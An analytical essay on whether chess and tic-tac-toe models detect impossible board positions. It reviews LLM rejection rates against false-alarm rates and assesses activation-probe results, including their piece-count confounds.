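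## Should a model notice that the position itself is impossible?

A model can move every piece legally and still not detect that White has two kings. The tests described so far can't reveal this failure because they score only the move.

Researchers treat answers to impossible boards in opposite ways. Mészáros and colleagues count it as a success when their network moves legally on a board that no game could reach, while Hu and colleagues count it as a failure when a language model gives an illegal position a score. Each standard makes sense for a different kind of board. A board where one side has three queens and eight pawns is unreachable but still has well-defined legal moves, whereas declining to answer is the better response to an invalid board, such as one where a side has two kings. Nearly all the illegal positions that Hu and colleagues used are invalid.

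Whether a model needs to detect an impossible position also depends on where its positions come from. A network that receives boards only from real games doesn't need to check them, but a program that evaluates positions typed in by people does, because one wrong letter in a FEN line can give White a second king.

### Why a chess policy can't object

None of the chess transformer's 1,968 outputs means "this position is impossible", so the network would still output a move even if it contained a perfect detector for extra kings.

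Spreading probability over many moves is weak evidence that a network has detected an impossible position, because the network will do the same in a quiet position with ten equally good moves. Training also never rewards the network for spreading its probability on impossible boards, since the training data contains none.

Another option is to add a 1,969th output for "illegal" and train the network to use it. The network would learn whatever most easily separates the illegal examples from the legal ones, which might just be the number of knights. To check whether it had learned anything more general, the researcher would have to test it on kinds of fault that weren't in the training examples.

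### Six language models told to check

A language model can flag an illegal position, and Hu and colleagues tested six models with a prompt that required this. Their paper first appeared in December 2025 and was revised in November 2026. The prompt instructed each model to validate the FEN line first. It listed four faults to check for (several kings of one colour, pawns on the first or eighth rank, impossible castling rights and an invalid en passant square) and added "any other rule violations". If the position was illegal, the model had to return null (no value) for both its evaluation and its estimate of White's chance of winning, and describe the fault in an error field.

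The test therefore measures how well a model carries out a check it has been told to make. It doesn't show whether the model would notice an impossible board without being told to look for one, which is probably harder.

The table gives the results for 500 illegal positions, along with each model's answer to one of them, a board with a white pawn on g1:

| Model | Positions rejected | Rejection rate | Answer to the pawn on g1 |
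|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 480 | 96.0% | Rejected |
| GPT-5.1 | 450 | 90.0% | +250 centipawns |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 411 | 82.2% | None (the call failed) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 397 | 79.4% | 0 centipawns |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 278 | 55.6% | +950 centipawns |
| DeepSeek Chat | 221 | 44.2% | +10,000 centipawns |

Gemini's error message correctly identified the pawn on g1 as the error. DeepSeek reported no error and gave White a 100% chance of winning, even though the prompt had mentioned this fault.

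The gap between Kimi and Claude is only 14 positions and could be due to chance. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.1 is too large to be due to chance, but it may not reflect better knowledge of chess. Hu and colleagues switched off Grok's extended reasoning because it made the model slow and expensive on chess positions. If the other models ran at their default settings, Gemini was the only one of the six that reasoned before answering. The prompt also required the answer to begin with a curly bracket, so a model without hidden reasoning could not list the pieces or count the kings before answering. Reasoning sharply reduced GPT-5's illegal moves on randomly arranged boards, and it might also improve the weaker models' rejection rates.

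Failed calls are a smaller problem. When a call returns nothing, as Kimi's did for the position with a pawn on g1, the model has neither accepted nor rejected the position, so a study should count such calls separately.

The first version of the paper also gives a separate count of "hallucinations", which it defines as numerical scores for illegal positions, and describes Claude's 26 as near zero. But Claude failed to reject 103 of the 500 positions, so 26 greatly understates how often it missed a fault.

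Many of the 500 positions lacked the fault named in their label, but all were illegal, so a program that returned null for every input would score 100%, higher than any of the six models. To interpret the rejection rates, we need to know how often the same models reject legal positions.

### Kings that were not there

The best evidence on this comes from the rotation test, in which Hu and colleagues turned 500 legal positions without pawns by 180 degrees. Across the six models, this is how often the answer was null:

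| Boards | Null answers out of 3,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 355 | 11.8% |
| Rotated | 1,367 | 45.6% |

The prompt also allowed a null answer when a model was uncertain about a legal position, but 1,324 of the 1,367 null answers on rotated boards gave illegality as the reason. Of those, 818 cited a second king of the same colour, although no board had one.

The prompt may have encouraged this mistake, since several kings of one colour was the first fault on its list. Rotation also changes the usual order of a FEN line. The line starts with the eighth rank, where black pieces normally stand, so it usually opens with lowercase letters. After rotation it often opens with White's capitals, and a model that relies on the usual order might take White's king for Black's, or count it twice. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, models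 with little or no reasoning also played illegal moves on more than half of the randomly arranged boards. Misreading the FEN line could contribute to both problems.

Some of these boards had impossible move counters, and a model could reasonably have objected to them. But the original boards had the same flaw and drew about a quarter as many null answers, and the flaw can't excuse the 818 imaginary kings.

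These false alarms also cast doubt on some of the correct rejections. Suppose a board has impossible castling rights, but a model rejects it for having a second king, which it doesn't. The rejection counts as correct even though the model missed the real fault. In the first version of their paper, Hu and colleagues proposed a stricter standard under which a model passes only if it names the violated rule, gives no score and recommends no move. A program could check whether the model named the right rule by comparing its error message with the faults that python-chess finds on the board.

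### Hits and false alarms by model

A fair comparison needs both rates for each model. The hit rate is the share of illegal positions that it rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of legal positions that it rejects. If a model says "illegal" equally often for both, its rejections carry no information. A simple measure of how well it tells them apart is therefore:

discrimination = hit rate − false-alarm rate

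Hu and colleagues published enough counts to estimate this. For each pair of boards, they recorded whether a model failed to evaluate one board, both or neither. The number of legal boards left unanswered, out of 1,000, is the number of pairs with one missing evaluation plus twice the number with two. The table gives this figure for the rotation test and for a colour-swap test, which paired ordinary positions from random play with copies in which White and Black were exchanged.

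| Model | Illegal boards rejected | Legal boards unanswered, colour swap | Legal boards unanswered, rotation | Discrimination, colour swap | Discrimination, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% | 2.2% | 14.0% | 87.8 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 15.1% | 31.0% | 80.9 | 65.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.4% | 1.7% | 21.2% | 77.7 | 58.2 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 82.2% | 9.6% | 41.3% | 72.6 | 40.9 |
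| DeepSeek Chat | 44.2% | 2.4% | 22.5% | 41.8 | 21.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.6% | 15.8% | 52.8% | 39.8 | 2.8 |

The last two columns are in percentage points. (A third test, which mirrored boards from left to right, is no use for this purpose. Mirroring moves a king on e1 to d1, which can turn a legal position into an illegal one, so some of the rejections may have been right.)

Gemini rejects 96% of illegal positions, the most of any model, but it also leaves 15% of ordinary legal positions unanswered. Its high score is therefore partly due to a greater tendency to reject any position, whereas the first version of the paper attributed it to strong safety training. GPT-5.1 scores higher than Gemini when false alarms are counted.

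The false-alarm figures are approximate because a board can go unanswered when a call fails, not only when the model declines it. In the rotation test, 1,828 boards went unanswered and 1,722 of those were null answers, which leaves 106 failed calls. At most three were Claude's, and the rest were Gemini's and Kimi's. Even if nearly all were Gemini's, Gemini would still have declined about 20% of the legal boards in that test, compared with 14% for GPT-5.1.

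The rotation column also combines the rotated boards with the originals, where false alarms were less common. The counts allow a closer estimate of Grok's rate on rotated boards alone. Grok gave null answers for both boards in 141 pairs and for one board in another 246. The other models gave at least 61 of the 355 null answers on original boards, so Grok gave at most 294 of them and must have rejected between 47% and 77% of the rotated boards. Its 55.6% rejection rate for illegal boards falls inside that range. On sparse, unfamiliar boards, Grok's rejections may be unrelated to whether the position is legal.

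How far a rejection can be trusted also depends on how common illegal positions are. If one position in ten were illegal and the legal ones resembled those in the rotation test, then out of 1,000 positions GPT-5.1 would correctly reject 90 and wrongly reject 126, so 42% of its rejections would be right. About 10% of Grok's would be right, the same as if it had rejected positions at random.

The estimates would be more reliable if the legal and illegal boards looked more alike. A program made the illegal boards by placing pieces in fixed patterns, while the legal ones came from random play, so a model could tell some of them apart without recognizing what makes a position illegal. Pairing each legal board with a nearly identical illegal one, such as a copy with one extra king, would avoid this.

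### How rejections distort other scores

Refusing to answer can also make a model look more consistent than it is. Hu and colleagues tested whether models evaluate a rotated board about the same as the original. In the first version of their paper, GPT-5.1's two evaluations differed by an average of 2,531 centipawns and Claude's by 627. They concluded that GPT-5.1 relies on memorised patterns and that Claude is a "robust reasoner".

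In the revised version, the average excludes pairs in which either board has no evaluation or has a score as extreme as those reserved for checkmate. That leaves 366 of GPT-5.1's 500 pairs but only 48 of Claude's. Claude left at least one board unanswered in 178 pairs and gave a checkmate-sized score in 274 more. Across all 500 pairs, GPT-5.1 evaluated the two boards consistently 2.8% of the time and Claude 3.2%. Neither model handles rotation well, and the large difference in their averages mostly reflects which pairs were included.

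### A perfect probe in tic-tac-toe

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity for information about whether a board is possible, instead of asking the model. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, did this with tic-tac-toe, where a program can list every position. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds an X or an O, so there are 3^9 = 19,683 boards. Only 5,478 of them can occur in a game in which X starts, the players alternate, and play stops when someone completes a line.

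Researchers trained three small language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for legal moves, correct answers and the right output format. The best of the three, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 11.7% legal moves to 100% when the prompt described the board in words.

Nagar and Tan then gave the models unreachable boards from a set of 5,000, none of which had appeared in training. The models responded with ordinary moves, as they did on legal boards. On many of the unreachable boards, a "legal" move can mean little more than one that fills an empty square. For example, if a board has six X's and one O, the rules don't determine whose turn it is.

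The researchers also trained probes on the models' activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. A probe is a simple classifier. The basic version multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the board "unreachable" if the total is high. They read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and tested each probe on boards it hadn't trained on.

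Nagar and Tan scored the probes by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen unreachable board a higher total than a randomly chosen legal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The legality probes reached 1.00 at every layer examined.

The models' activations differed reliably between legal and unreachable boards, but their moves showed no sign of the difference. Nagar and Tan interpret this as a gap between what a network represents and what it acts on. In an appendix, they caution that the models were never trained to flag illegal boards, so it is no surprise that they kept playing, and that the probe's success partly reflects simple differences in the number of pieces. They present the result as an illustration, not as evidence that the models had encoded the rules that determine which boards can occur.

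### How far counting gets

The word "partly" understates the caution about piece counts. In a real game, there are either as many X's as O's or one more X. All but 568 of the 14,205 unreachable boards break this rule. Even if the experiment's 5,000 boards included all 568 exceptions, at least 4,432 of them, or 89%, had impossible piece counts.

A classifier that only counted pieces would separate those boards from the legal ones perfectly and have to guess on the rest. Its AUC would be at least:

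0.886 + 0.114 / 2 = 0.94

If the sample contained all 568 boards with normal counts, the probes must have used more than the counts to reach 1.00. If it contained only a few of them, the counts would have been enough.

The probes also scored 1.00 on Qwen2.5-1.5B before its reinforcement learning began, so they could distinguish legal from unreachable boards before the model had trained on any board from the experiment. This fits poorly with the paper's suggestion that the model registers these boards as unlike its training data. The model may have learned something about tic-tac-toe from ordinary text, but a language model given a list of X's and O's will probably encode some information about how many there are, whether or not it has learned the game.

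Nagar and Tan did rule out the possibility that their probe had merely fit arbitrary labels, since a probe with enough freedom can fit almost any. They shuffled the labels "legal" and "unreachable" 999 times and trained a new probe each time. The highest AUC these probes reached on held-out boards was 0.56. The original probe had therefore found a real difference between the two sets of boards, but the test can't show whether that difference was piece counts.

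Their probes also identified whose turn it was with perfect accuracy. The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between boards with X to move and boards with O to move, then added multiples of it while the model was answering. They tried this at six layers, and the model never switched from a move for one player to a move for the other. A probe for legality could likewise be reading information that the model doesn't use.

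### A test that counting alone can't pass

The 568 unreachable boards with normal piece counts make a better test possible. On all of them, at least one player has a completed line. In 156 cases both players do, which can't happen because the game would have stopped at the first line. The other 412 have one completed line but the wrong number of pieces, because somebody moved after the game was over. Together with the finished games that are legal, they form this pattern:

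| Completed line | Equal numbers of X and O | One more X than O |
|---|---|---|
| X only | 316 boards, unreachable | 626 boards, reachable |
| O only | 316 boards, reachable | 96 boards, unreachable |

Here is a board from each row, both with three X's and three O's:

| Unreachable | Reachable |
|---|---|
| `XXX / OO. / ..O` | `OOO / XX. / ..X` |

On the left, X completed a line with its third piece, so O should never have placed its own third piece. On the right, O won with the last move of the game.

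A researcher could take equal numbers of boards from all four groups. Half the boards in each column and each row would then be reachable, so a model would have to both count pieces and look for a completed line to tell which ones are. Using only boards with six or seven pieces allows 84 boards from each group, 336 in all, and also prevents the total number of pieces from revealing the answer. The prompts would have to state whose turn it is in a way that doesn't depend on whether the board is legal.

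As a baseline, the researcher should train the same simple probe on a list of what stands on the nine squares. If the probe does much better with the model's activations than with the list, the model has partly combined the two facts. If it does equally well with both, the activations add nothing beyond the list. A more powerful probe would be harder to interpret because it could combine the facts itself.

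A good score on this test would show only that the model contains the information. To find out whether the model can use it, a researcher could allow "impossible" as an answer, reward the model for giving it on some kinds of unreachable board, and then test it on other kinds, such as boards on which both players have a line. A model that already represented impossibility in general should need few examples and also give the answer on the new kinds. One that relied on counting should keep playing moves on boards with normal counts.

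Researchers could try the same approach on the chess transformer. They could train a probe on pairs of boards that differ in whether the pawns can account for the extra pieces, then test it on pairs like the one with the trapped king, in which the unreachable board has no possible last move. There is little reason to expect the probe to succeed, because every board in the network's training data came from a real game, so detecting impossible boards would never have helped the network predict a move.
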